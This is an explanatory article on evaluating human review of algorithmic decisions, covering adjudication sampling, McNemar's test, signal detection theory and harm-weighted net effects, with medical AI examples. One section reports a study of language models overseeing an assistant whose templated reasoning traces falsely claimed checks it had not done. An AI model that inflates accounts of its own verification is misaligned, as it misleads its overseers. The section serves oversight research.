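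Researchers who evaluate medical tests make a similar mistake when they retest only the samples on which a new test and an older one disagree. This can only improve the new test's score, because nobody looks for errors where the two tests agreed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, calls the practice discrepancy analysis and notes that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes a worked example of the problems. It is better to publish the original scores and report the retests separately, as *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* does.

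Studies of AI can have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* describes an evaluation in the Welsh health service in which researchers accepted a diagnosis as correct whenever the pathologist and the AI agreed. If both had missed a cancer, the researchers would have counted the diagnosis as correct. In the study by Boussina and colleagues, the physician did check a random 10% of the cases on which the model and the abstractors agreed, and found no errors. But that was only about nine cases. If one in ten of the agreed answers had been wrong, a sample of nine would still have contained no errors 39% of the time.

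The benefits office could give adjudicators a random 500 of its 9,515 accepted answers, mixed in with the overrides so that they cannot tell which is which. The adjudicators would find about 16 of the 500 wrong. Scaling up to all 9,515 and allowing for chance, the office would estimate that reviewers missed between roughly 160 and 450 errors, and so caught between about 31% and 56% of all errors. A larger sample would narrow these ranges.

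The office may also want to examine claims that look suspicious, but it should keep them out of the estimate. *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift*, an audit of AI-written X-ray reports, drew 70 cases at random and chose another 20 deliberately, and left the 20 out of its main percentages.

### Cases nobody can settle

Some disagreements have no clear answer. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers followed up 62 results where tests had disagreed and could not resolve 34 of them, five because too little fluid was left to test. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a case in which the researchers suspected that a person had overlooked something but lacked the evidence to call it an error.

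Leaving such cases out means assuming that they would divide between right and wrong in the same proportion as the others. A safer method is to calculate the net effect twice, counting every unsettled override first as a caught error and then as an introduced one. Suppose the benefits office's adjudicators find 175 caught errors and 250 introduced errors, and cannot settle 60 overrides. Review then introduced more errors than it caught even in the best case, where the net effect is 235 − 250 = −15. In the worst case it is 175 − 310 = −135.

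If the adjudicators settled only 385 overrides, with 160 errors caught and 225 introduced, the net effect could be anywhere from +35 to −165, depending on the remaining 100. The office would not know whether review had helped. Unsettled overrides cannot change whether the net effect is positive or negative if there are fewer of them than the difference between the two settled counts.

### Outcomes that are neither simply right nor wrong

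When there are more than two possible answers, or the output is an amount or a document, the office needs more codes. It should write them down before adjudication starts.

| What the reviewer did | How to count the case | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong answer with another wrong answer | Missed error | That the reviewer overrode it |
| Moved a wrong amount closer to the right one | Missed error, unless the result is within a set tolerance | The size of the error before and after |
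| Fixed one fault and added another | Missed error | One fault removed and one added |
| Changed the wording of a correct answer without changing its meaning | Correct output left standing | A harmless edit |

When a reviewer only partly corrects a decision, the size of the remaining error is often more informative than the number of errors. If the algorithm awards £300, the right amount is £400 and the reviewer changes it to £350, the decision is still wrong, but the claimant loses £50 instead of £100. Changing the award to £500 would have left the error the same size, but in the claimant's favour.

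A document may contain several faults, so the adjudicator should list them by type in both the draft and the final version. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a form on which doctors recorded wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and biased language in AI-drafted notes. Completing such a form for the draft shows what the reviewer had to fix, and completing it for the final version too shows any faults the reviewer added.

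A middle category such as "partly right" needs a precise definition. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person and a language model labelled 521 details from bibliographic references and disagreed systematically. The person counted a preprint's identifier as a partial match for the published article, because they were the same work, but the model did not. Substituting the person's labels for the model's changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. An office can check how much its own definition matters by recalculating the net effect under each plausible one.

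With three grades, the paired table has nine cells, which separate small changes from large ones. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* used such a table to compare an AI judge with a panel of radiologists on 1,200 responses. Of the responses the panel found accurate, the judge rated 102 ambiguous, but of those the panel found inaccurate, it rated only two accurate. A simple disagreement rate would have counted both kinds of disagreement equally.

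### Planted test cases

A random sample finds missed errors slowly, because most accepted answers are right. An office can instead mix cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work and make sure the resulting decisions never take effect. If it plants 100 wrong answers and reviewers correct 40, their catch rate is 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points.

The result depends on which errors the office plants. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a test in which researchers altered a table of facts taken from published studies and asked a language model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong dates and one of four passages of random text, but none of the 40 cells affected by swapped rows and columns. These figures don't measure how well people catch errors, but they are a reason to report the catch rate separately for each type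 of error.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the algorithm's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing how often a checker misses each kind. If reviewers miss the algorithm's real mistakes more often than planted ones, the planted cases overstate the catch rate.

Planted errors alone measure the catch rate but not the false-override rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes matched fault-free cases in its proposed test set, although the indicators it suggests for human review count only planted faults. The office needs fault-free cases too, and many more of them than planted errors. If reviewers overturned 30 of 1,000 correct answers, the false-override rate would be 3%, with a margin of error from about 1.9% to 4.1%. That range includes the office's break-even rate of 2.1%, so even 1,000 correct cases would not quite settle whether review does harm. The mixture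 should also resemble ordinary work, since reviewers who see mostly errors may come to expect them, as Edakoth and colleagues warned about their face-matching experiment.

### The paired table and its margin of error

Once adjudicators have settled which answers were right, the benefits office can fill in a table with one entry for each claim.

| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
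|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 9,215 | 285 | 9,500 |
| Algorithm wrong | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 9,415 | 585 | 10,000 |

McNemar's test asks whether chance alone could explain the difference between the 200 caught errors and the 285 introduced ones. It ignores the other 9,515 claims, since review did not alter whether they were right. If review had no overall effect on accuracy, each of the 485 would be equally likely to be a caught error or an introduced one, and the office would expect about 242 of each. With b for caught errors and c for introduced errors, the test statistic is:

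(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (200 − 285)² ÷ 485 = 14.9

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 14.9 or more about once in 10,000 times, so the office can be confident that the difference is real.

The test does not show how large the effect is. For that the office needs an interval around the net effect per case, where n is the number of cases:

(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

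For the benefits office, this is −0.0085 ± 0.0043, which means review raised the error rate by 0.85 percentage points. That is about 85 extra errors in every 10,000 claims, with a 95% interval from about 42 to 128.

Both calculations require two answers for each claim. If the office had compared the 5% error rate on one set of 10,000 claims with the 5.85% rate on a different set, the margin of error would have been ±0.63 points instead of ±0.43, because differences between the claims would have added noise.

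When there are few disagreements, the office should use the exact version of McNemar's test, which calculates the probability directly, as for coin tosses. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* used it on 37 patients to check whether an automated judge favoured AI diagnoses over human ones. The test found no sign of bias, but the researchers note that there were too few disagreements to detect much. The hospital study's disagreements split six to four, which gives a p-value of 0.75, so those ten cases cannot show whether the model or the abstractors were more accurate.

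The interval is also accurate only if the claims are independent of one another, which is doubtful when a few people review thousands of them. If the office has 20 reviewers with equal caseloads, and each reviewer's net effect typically differs from the average by one percentage point, the margin grows from ±0.43 to about ±0.6 points. Boussina, Allison and colleagues allowed for this kind of grouping in their sepsis trial, where each physician treated several patients.

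Unsettled cases widen the range further. If adjudicators could not settle 60 of the overrides, the office should calculate one interval for the best case and another for the worst. Together, the intervals run from 1.78 points worse to 0.28 points better, before allowing for differences between reviewers. The office would know that review had added errors to these 10,000 claims, but could not be confident that it would add errors to the next 10,000.

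## How reviewer strictness moves both kinds of error

The benefits office's reviewers have a catch rate of 40% and a false-override rate of 3%. Both rates would fall if managers told the reviewers to override only when they were nearly certain, and both would rise if managers told them to act on any doubt. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s to study how people spot faint or ambiguous signals, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and their readiness to act on a doubt.

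### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose each claim leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion that the algorithm got it wrong. Wrong answers usually raise more suspicion than right ones, but some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The basic version of the theory assumes that suspicion within each group follows a bell curve, and that both curves have the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing, while at 3 they overlap only a little.

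The criterion is the degree of suspicion at which the reviewer overrides a decision. A stricter criterion requires stronger evidence of an error. Because some correct decisions look as suspicious as some wrong ones, a reviewer who relaxes the criterion catches more errors but also introduces more. Only better sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong decisions from correct ones, can raise the catch rate without raising the false-override rate.

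Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed describing oversight in these terms. They argue that oversight depends on people detecting errors reliably, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect sensitivity, the criterion (which they call response bias), or both. The distinction helps an organisation decide whether reviewers need better information or training because they cannot see the errors, or different instructions because they see them but set the criterion in the wrong place. Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, but nobody can say whether a reviewer detected unfairness until someone chooses a standard of fairness.

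### Finding the best criterion

The two rates are enough to calculate sensitivity:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(3%) is −1.88. The office's reviewers therefore have a sensitivity of −0.25 + 1.88, or about 1.63.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best criterion of someone looking for a rare event, such as a cyberattack or a disease. If the rare event is a wrong output, the formula becomes:

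evidence needed = (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of an introduced error ÷ cost of a missed error)

The resulting ratio is how many times more common a given degree of suspicion must be among wrong outputs than among right ones before the reviewer should override. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the office's ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. Before a reviewer opens a claim, the odds are 19 to 1 that the algorithm got it right, so the evidence against its answer must be stronger than 19 to 1 for a change to be more likely to help than to harm.

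The reviewers now override when the evidence reaches only about 5.7 to 1. On a borderline claim, that leaves a 23% chance that the algorithm was wrong, and they change the answer anyway. To find the rates that the best criterion would produce, the office can convert the ratio into a position on the scale of suspicion, measured from the average correct answer:

criterion = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(evidence needed) ÷ d′ = 0.81 + 2.94 ÷ 1.63 = 2.62

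The current criterion is 1.88. Raising it to 2.62 would cut the catch rate to about 16% and the false-override rate to about 0.4%. The table shows how the same reviewers would perform at this and other criteria if their sensitivity did not change.

| Catch rate | False-override rate | Caught | Introduced | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.5% | 300 | 805 | −505 |
| 40% (now) | 3.0% | 200 | 285 | −85 |
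| 30% | 1.6% | 150 | 149 | +1 |
| 25% | 1.1% | 125 | 101 | +24 |
| 16% (best) | 0.4% | 80 | 41 | +39 |
| 5% | 0.05% | 25 | 5 | +20 |

Moving from the office's present criterion to the best one cuts the number of caught errors by more than half but changes the net effect from a loss of 85 to a gain of 39. A manager who judged staff by the errors they caught would mistake this improvement for a sharp decline. If the manager set a target of 300 caught errors, staff could reach it without any improvement in skill by overriding more, but they would introduce 805 errors. The earlier example of managers urging vigilance assumed rates of 60% and 6%, which was generous, because reviewers would have needed slightly better sensitivity to catch 300 errors while introducing only 570.

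Accuracy can also hide differences in strictness. The reviewers who catch 25% of errors and those who catch 5% improve the office's accuracy by nearly the same amount, but the first group overrides 226 claims and the second 30. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which evaluates two styles of AI assistance, calls such a difference in criterion a "hidden bias". It finds that the design of the assistance can change how much evidence people require, even if they are experts in the subject.

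The best criterion depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed error did about 3.3 times as much harm as an introduced one, the reviewers' present criterion would be exactly right, so the office needs to decide how to weigh the two harms before it tells anyone to be stricter. The sensitivity figure is also uncertain. If it came from the planted cases described earlier, 100 wrong answers and 1,000 right ones, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.9, and the best possible net effect would be between about 11 and 80 fewer errors.

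Raising sensitivity would help more than any change in strictness. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 2.5 and the best criterion for that sensitivity would catch about 264 errors and introduce about 72, for a net gain of 192.

The least skilled reviewers may be the most inclined to override an algorithm. In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer had people classify items with the help of systems of varying quality. Their model of how much people should contribute predicted behaviour well, except that participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it. These participants had the most to gain from a strict criterion for overriding the system.

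### When errors are rare

Reviewers also change their criterion without being told to. The best-known evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target in a cluttered picture. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards.

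*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one. This shift in criterion averaged 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology, while sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals favored striking results and that the true average is lower. The analysis also left out more than half of the qualifying comparisons because their publications gave too little data.

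For someone reviewing an algorithm, the rare target is a wrong output. If reviewers behave as searchers do, a better algorithm will make them stricter, and they will overturn a smaller share of both wrong and correct outputs. The earlier calculation for an improved algorithm held both rates fixed, so it overstated the harm from reviewers who adapt. With the best criterion for each algorithm, the same reviewers would remove a net total of about 159 errors when the algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, 39 at 5% and only 5 at 2%. With fixed rates, the net totals were 130, −85 and −214. Some of the low-prevalence effect is therefore sensible, since people who expect few targets ought to demand more evidence. It becomes a failing when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with a tumour or a gun.

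Whether reviewers would adapt depends partly on feedback. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift was larger when people heard after every picture whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people how rare targets are. Benefits staff seldom get such confirmation. In some experiments on sorting items into categories, people without feedback did the opposite and widened a category as its members became rarer. Reviewers who did the same would start to see errors in outputs they used to accept, and would overturn more correct ones as the algorithm improved. These experiments used simple items and pictures, so they don't show which way claims reviewers would shift, but an office can find out by measuring both rates again after each update to its algorithm.

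Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their last response, and many of the misses disappeared. This suggests that people had often noticed the target but answered "nothing there" out of habit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people about their attention while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of pictures, and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. People who answer "nothing there" without looking catch fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms, so the calculation partly treats their inattention as a stricter criterion. An undo button might help hasty reviewers, while inattentive ones might need shorter sessions. Telling either group to override more readily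 would mostly add false overrides.

Attempts to reduce the effect have often changed how readily people report a target without changing their ability to tell targets from non-targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only inserting short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback among the ordinary searches improved detection, and it also raised false alarms.

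An organisation can cause such a shift through the test cases it uses, as a field experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows. People on an online platform for labelling medical images had to pick out blast cells, which are cancerous white blood cells. Blasts always made up 20% of the cells in the images that needed labels. The researchers varied whether blasts made up 20% or 50% of the practice images that came with feedback, and whether people answered yes or no or estimated a probability. The balanced practice images led people to miss fewer blasts in the real ones but raise more false alarms. The benefits office needs stricter reviewers if the two kinds of error are equally serious, and giving them feedback on test cases that were half errors would make them less strict.

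Adding reviewers does not necessarily reduce missed cases. In earlier experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, where 10% of cells were blasts, individuals missed an average of 51.1% of the blasts, and majority votes among seven people missed even more. A majority vote amplifies the most common judgement, so it catches more blasts only if most people would recognise them.

Rarity can also affect some types of error more than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of 78 illegal items in a mobile game that simulates airport screening. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer could likewise learn to catch an algorithm's common mistakes but keep missing the unusual ones, which a single catch rate would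 not show.

### An experiment with AI models as overseers

Some organisations now have one AI model check another's work, and signal detection theory applies to these checkers too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, released in September 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested five language models as overseers. No people took part, so the experiment cannot show how a human reviewer would have behaved.

In each of 19 tasks, an AI assistant recommended a restaurant to a user who had set several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The recommendation either met all of them or broke exactly one. The overseer saw real customer reviews, always including one that exposed the broken requirement, and had to accept or reject the recommendation. The researchers varied how much the assistant claimed to have checked. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others came with a short or detailed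 trace, an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. In the most elaborate version, the assistant claimed to have verified the requirement that the flawed recommendation broke. The researchers wrote the traces from a template.

A confident account of careful checking made several of the overseers more suspicious. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, showing overseers a detailed trace instead of none cut the share of flawed recommendations they missed from 1.4% to 0%, but raised the share of correct recommendations they rejected from 39% to 60%. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole drop to overseers rejecting more readily, because their estimated sensitivity, or ability to tell flawed recommendations from correct ones, did not fall. But sensitivity is hard to measure when overseers catch nearly every flaw, because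 the formula breaks down at 100% and the result then depends on a statistical correction.

Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the detailed trace would prevent 7 misses and cause about 105 extra false rejections. It would be worth using only if a miss were at least about 15 times as bad as a false rejection. If only 5% of recommendations were flawed, as at the benefits office, the same changes in the two error rates would raise that threshold to about 285 times.

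The averages hide large differences among the models. One rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no trace and 96% when it saw the most elaborate one, and it was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one. The two Anthropic models changed little. Telling the overseer which restaurant each review described cut false rejections by up to 32 percentage points, although longer traces still increased them in the other three models. The experiment had only 19 tasks and always showed the overseer a decisive review, so it does not settle whether a persuasive trace could hide an error that was harder to find. It does show that an organisation could change how strict its checker is by changing the paperwork, and would not notice if it monitored only the errors caught.

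### Limits of the theory

A single pair of rates isn't enough to test the assumption that both bell curves have the same spread. Wrong answers may vary more than right ones in how suspicious they look, because some are obvious and others look right. If their spread were a quarter wider than that of right answers, the office's two rates would imply a best net effect of about +58 instead of +39. If it were a fifth narrower, the best net effect would be about +18. All three cases favour a much stricter criterion, so that advice depends less on the equal-spread assumption than the forecast net effect does.

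The office could avoid the assumption by asking reviewers how likely each answer is to be wrong, not just whether to change it. After adjudication, it could count the errors caught and introduced at every threshold and choose the best one. Epping and colleagues found that asking for probabilities reduced misses compared with asking for yes or no. It also let them correct people's tendency to underestimate the chance of a rare event.

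A more serious problem is that the same reviewer may be good at some cases and poor at others. Suppose 1,000 of the office's claims involve a hardship that the file does not record but the applicant can explain.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Caught | Introduced | Net effect | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded hardship | 200 | 800 | 150 | 40 | +110 | 2.3 |
| All other claims | 300 | 8,700 | 50 | 245 | −195 | 0.9 |
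| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 200 | 285 | −85 | 1.63 |

Neither group has the overall sensitivity of 1.63. Making everyone stricter on every claim would lose some of the good overrides in the first row to avoid the bad ones in the second. If reviewers kept their present criterion for the hardship claims and left the rest alone, the net effect would be +110, well above the +39 that appeared to be the best available in the single calculation. The office therefore has to calculate the two rates separately for any group of cases in which reviewers might know something the algorithm does not.

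The algorithm's answer can define such a group. Douer and Meyer note that a person with a reliable aid should use one criterion when the system raises an alarm and another when it does not, because the alarm changes the odds. Suppose 200 of the office's 2,000 refusals and 300 of its 8,000 awards were wrong. A reviewer who considers both kinds of error equally bad should change a refusal only if the evidence is at least 9 times as likely when the refusal is wrong as when it is right. For an award, the ratio should be at least about 26.

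Sensitivity can also change with effort, since a reviewer who expects few errors may not look hard enough to find them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a person who stops checking a draft when another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute of later work. If finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it wastes ten hours, this person lets a fault through in about 0.85% of drafts, whether 5% or 10% of the drafts started out faulty. The catch rate would be about 83% if 5% were faulty and 92% if 10% were, and it would fall to zero once fewer than 0.85% were. A better algorithm would then save time but leave the share of faulty final drafts unchanged until it was good enough to need no checking.

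Lijo, an independent researcher, has not tested this on people, and he assumes that checking never introduces an error. His experiment used AI reviewers that compared business briefs with company filings. When he told the reviewers that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. If people respond similarly, an office that emphasizes its algorithm's accuracy to its reviewers could reduce both their sensitivity and their willingness to override it.

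## Weighting errors by the harm they do

The benefits office has so far counted a wrongly refused claim and a wrongly paid claim as one error each, although they do different amounts of harm. A family wrongly refused may miss its rent, whereas a wrong payment costs public money that the office can sometimes recover. If wrongful refusals are much worse than wrongful payments, a review that adds 85 errors in total could still do more good than harm.

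To find out, the office sorts its errors by kind. For each kind, it subtracts the errors introduced from the errors caught and multiplies the difference by a harm weight. Then it adds up the results:

weighted net effect = sum, over all kinds of error, of harm weight × (caught − introduced)

Suppose the algorithm's 500 errors are 200 wrongful denials and 300 wrongful payments, and that review changes them like this:

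| | Algorithm alone | Caught | Introduced | After review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 200 | 120 | 85 | 165 | 35 fewer |
| Wrongful payments | 300 | 80 | 200 | 420 | 120 more |
| All errors | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 | 85 more |

These reviewers are lenient, turning 320 refusals into awards and only 165 awards into refusals, so they prevent some wrongful denials but also pay many people who do not qualify. If a wrongful payment has weight 1 and a wrongful denial has weight w, the weighted net effect of review is 35w − 120. This is zero when w is 120 ÷ 35, so review is worth having only if a wrongful denial is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a wrongful payment. The net effect is −50 at a weight of 2, +55 at 5 and +230 at 10.

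The results are in units of one wrongful payment, so the office can compare them with the cost of its staff. If an average wrongful payment costs £600, a result of +55 is worth £33,000, or £3.30 for each of the 10,000 claims reviewed, which pays for a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, argue that evaluations of AI advice usually leave out the cost of experts' time. Their example is having two radiologists read each scan, which improves accuracy but has not become common in the United States because of doubts about its cost-effectiveness.

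The break-even weight is also much less certain than "3.4" suggests, because it depends on small differences between counts. For a given w, the margin of error around the weighted net effect is:

± 1.96 × √(w² × (caught + introduced denials) + (caught + introduced payments))

At a weight of 5, the result is +55 ± 144. By the same formula, the office could be confident that review does harm only if the weight is below about 1.7, and that it does good only if the weight is above about 17. Between those values, 10,000 claims are too few to show whether review would help with the next 10,000.

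### From a weight to a probability

Most people find it hard to say how many times worse one error is than another. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a method that avoids this difficulty for doctors who use a model to predict disease. The usual measures of accuracy don't account for what happens to patients, and a full analysis of the consequences often requires data that nobody has collected. Vickers and Elkin's method requires only the data used to test the model and a probability that expresses the doctor's priorities.

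Take a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. If the patient has cancer, the biopsy brings a benefit B, and if not, it does a harm H. When the chance of cancer is low, the likely harm is greater than the likely benefit, and when the chance is high, the reverse is true. At some probability in between, the threshold probability or pt, the two are equal:

pt × B = (1 − pt) × H, so H ÷ B = pt ÷ (1 − pt)

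The threshold therefore implies a harm weight. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 5% risk treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The threshold then goes into a measure called net benefit. A true positive is a patient with the disease whom the model would treat, and a false positive is a patient without it whom the model would also treat:

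net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × pt ÷ (1 − pt)

A decision curve plots this figure over a range of thresholds, next to the figures for treating everybody and treating nobody. A model that does worse than both at the doctor's threshold is useless to that doctor, however accurate it is.

At the benefits office, paying a claim is the equivalent of treating a patient. The break-even weight of 3.4 corresponds to a threshold of 1 ÷ 4.4, or about 23%. A manager who believes that review is worthwhile should therefore be willing to pay a claimant with only a 23% chance of qualifying. Many managers would find that easier to judge than a ratio of harms, and some would probably be unwilling to pay.

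If the office paid all 10,000 claims without checking any, it would make no wrongful denials and 2,100 wrongful payments. That is 165 fewer wrongful denials and 1,680 more wrongful payments than with the reviewed decisions, so paying every claim would be better if a wrongful denial were more than about 10 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

| How many times worse a wrongful denial is | Threshold for paying | Best of the three options |
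|---|---|---|
| Under 3.4 | Above 23% | Algorithm alone |
| 3.4 to 10.2 | 9% to 23% | Algorithm with review |
| Over 10.2 | Below 9% | Pay every claim |

If a wrongful denial is 20 times as bad as a wrongful payment, the office should stop checking claims and pay everyone, so that weight doesn't justify review. The table is based on the unlikely assumption that no more ineligible people would apply if the office paid everyone. It also leaves out other options, such as reviewing only the refusals.

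### An index that hides its weights

Medical researchers have another popular way of combining the two kinds of change, the net reclassification improvement, or NRI. According to *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, Pencina and colleagues proposed it to show whether a new measurement, such as a blood test, improves a risk model. Adding the measurement moves some patients into a higher risk category and others into a lower one. The index, as *Derivation and assessment of risk prediction models using case-cohort data* sets it out, looks separately at people who went on to have the disease and people who did not:

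NRI = (moved up − moved down) ÷ all people with the disease + (moved down − moved up) ÷ all people without it

Human review also moves people between categories, so an evaluator could apply the index to it. Of the office's 10,000 claimants, 7,900 qualify for the benefit. Review moves 120 of them from refusal to payment and 85 from payment to refusal, a net gain of 35 ÷ 7,900, or 0.4%. Of the 2,100 who do not qualify, it moves 80 from payment to refusal and 200 from refusal to payment, a net loss of 120 ÷ 2,100, or 5.7%. The NRI is the gain minus the loss, about −0.053.

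Dividing by the size of each group has the same effect as choosing a harm weight, although the formula contains none. Each wrongful payment counts for 1 ÷ 2,100 and each wrongful denial for 1 ÷ 7,900, so a wrongful payment counts 3.8 times as much as a wrongful denial. That weight comes only from the mix of claimants, and hardly anyone at the office would choose it. If half the claimants qualified, the two errors would count equally. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, a missed case would count 19 times as much as a false alarm, and where 1% have it, 99 times as much. Those weights may be reasonable, but nobody has defended them on the grounds of harm. Dividing both changes by the total number of claims would not avoid the problem, because it would give every error the same weight.

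A single index can also hide what kind of improvement occurred. *Development and validation of two SCORE-based cardiovascular risk prediction models* compares a standard European score for the risk of heart and circulatory disease with a version adapted for Eastern Europe. The new version had a positive NRI both in the data used to build it (+0.07) and in separate test data (+0.14). The gain came mainly from classifying healthy people better in the first dataset, and from spotting more of the people who became ill in the second. That difference matters to a doctor who cares much more about one than the other.

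Pepe, Fang and colleagues, in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, found a more basic fault. A measurement that carries no information can produce a positive NRI if the model's probabilities are systematically off. Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, reviewed the versions of the index and concluded that anyone who wants one number should use the improvement in net benefit. Net benefit also depends on a weight, but the user has to state it.

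### Cancers and clinic visits

In November 2024, a dermatology department in north-west England began using an AI system called DERM to assess suspicious skin lesions. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed over three months. For 711 of them, the AI suggested a diagnosis and the patient went straight to a dermatologist in person. A dermatologist checked the other 519 remotely, including every case the AI proposed to discharge. The AI could not analyse 208 of these because the image was too poor, which left 311 AI decisions for people to review.

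The reviewing dermatologists discharged 231 of the 311 and sent 80 for an in-person appointment. Of those 80, 35 had a biopsy, and four turned out to have cancers that the AI had called benign. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that it may be too early to let the AI discharge patients without human review, as recent British policy allows.

Review caught four cancers, but it also led to appointments for people without cancer whom the AI would have discharged. Earnshaw and colleagues do not report what the AI recommended for the 76 patients without cancer who were given appointments, though the automatic check on every planned discharge suggests that it recommended discharging many of them. If it recommended discharging them all, review added 76 ÷ 4, or 19, visits for each cancer caught, which is the most possible on these counts. If it recommended seeing 30 of them, the figure would be 11 or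 12.

The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only four cancers among 80 patients. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 12%, which means between about 7 and 70 extra visits per cancer. Some of the 80 patients, at most 31, also had biopsies they did not need.

At 19 visits per cancer, review is worthwhile for anyone who would want to see a patient in person at a 5% risk of cancer. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert or for further tests, so 5% is its most cautious threshold. An appointment takes up the patient's time and, in an overstretched department, may delay someone else who has cancer. Earnshaw and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, since about a fifth of patients never needed a dermatologist's appointment,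 but leave the economic analysis to others.

The four cancers were not equally dangerous either. Three were basal cell carcinomas and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, and Earnshaw and colleagues say that delay is particularly harmful for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma. If a doctor judged a missed basal cell carcinoma to be a fifth as bad as a missed squamous cell carcinoma, the four would count as 1.6 squamous cell carcinomas, with up to about 48 visits needed for each.

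The harm the AI would have done alone also depends on hospital policy. The AI labelled three more patients' cancers, one of them an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch. These patients still saw a dermatologist because this department gives appointments to patients with actinic keratosis. A hospital that put such patients at the back of the queue could count seven cancers at risk instead of four.

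The study also compares the AI's labels with dermatologists' own, and the ranking again depends on how the errors are weighted. Among the 353 lesions that went to biopsy, the AI flagged 95.3% of the cancers and 79% of the harmless lesions, while dermatologists flagged 88.5% and 39%. By those percentages, the AI flagged about 10 more cancers and raised about 82 more false alarms. Its labels were therefore better only if a missed cancer is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. The comparison is limited because it includes only lesions that a dermatologist had already found suspicious enough to cut out or sample.

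### A randomised trial of bail decisions

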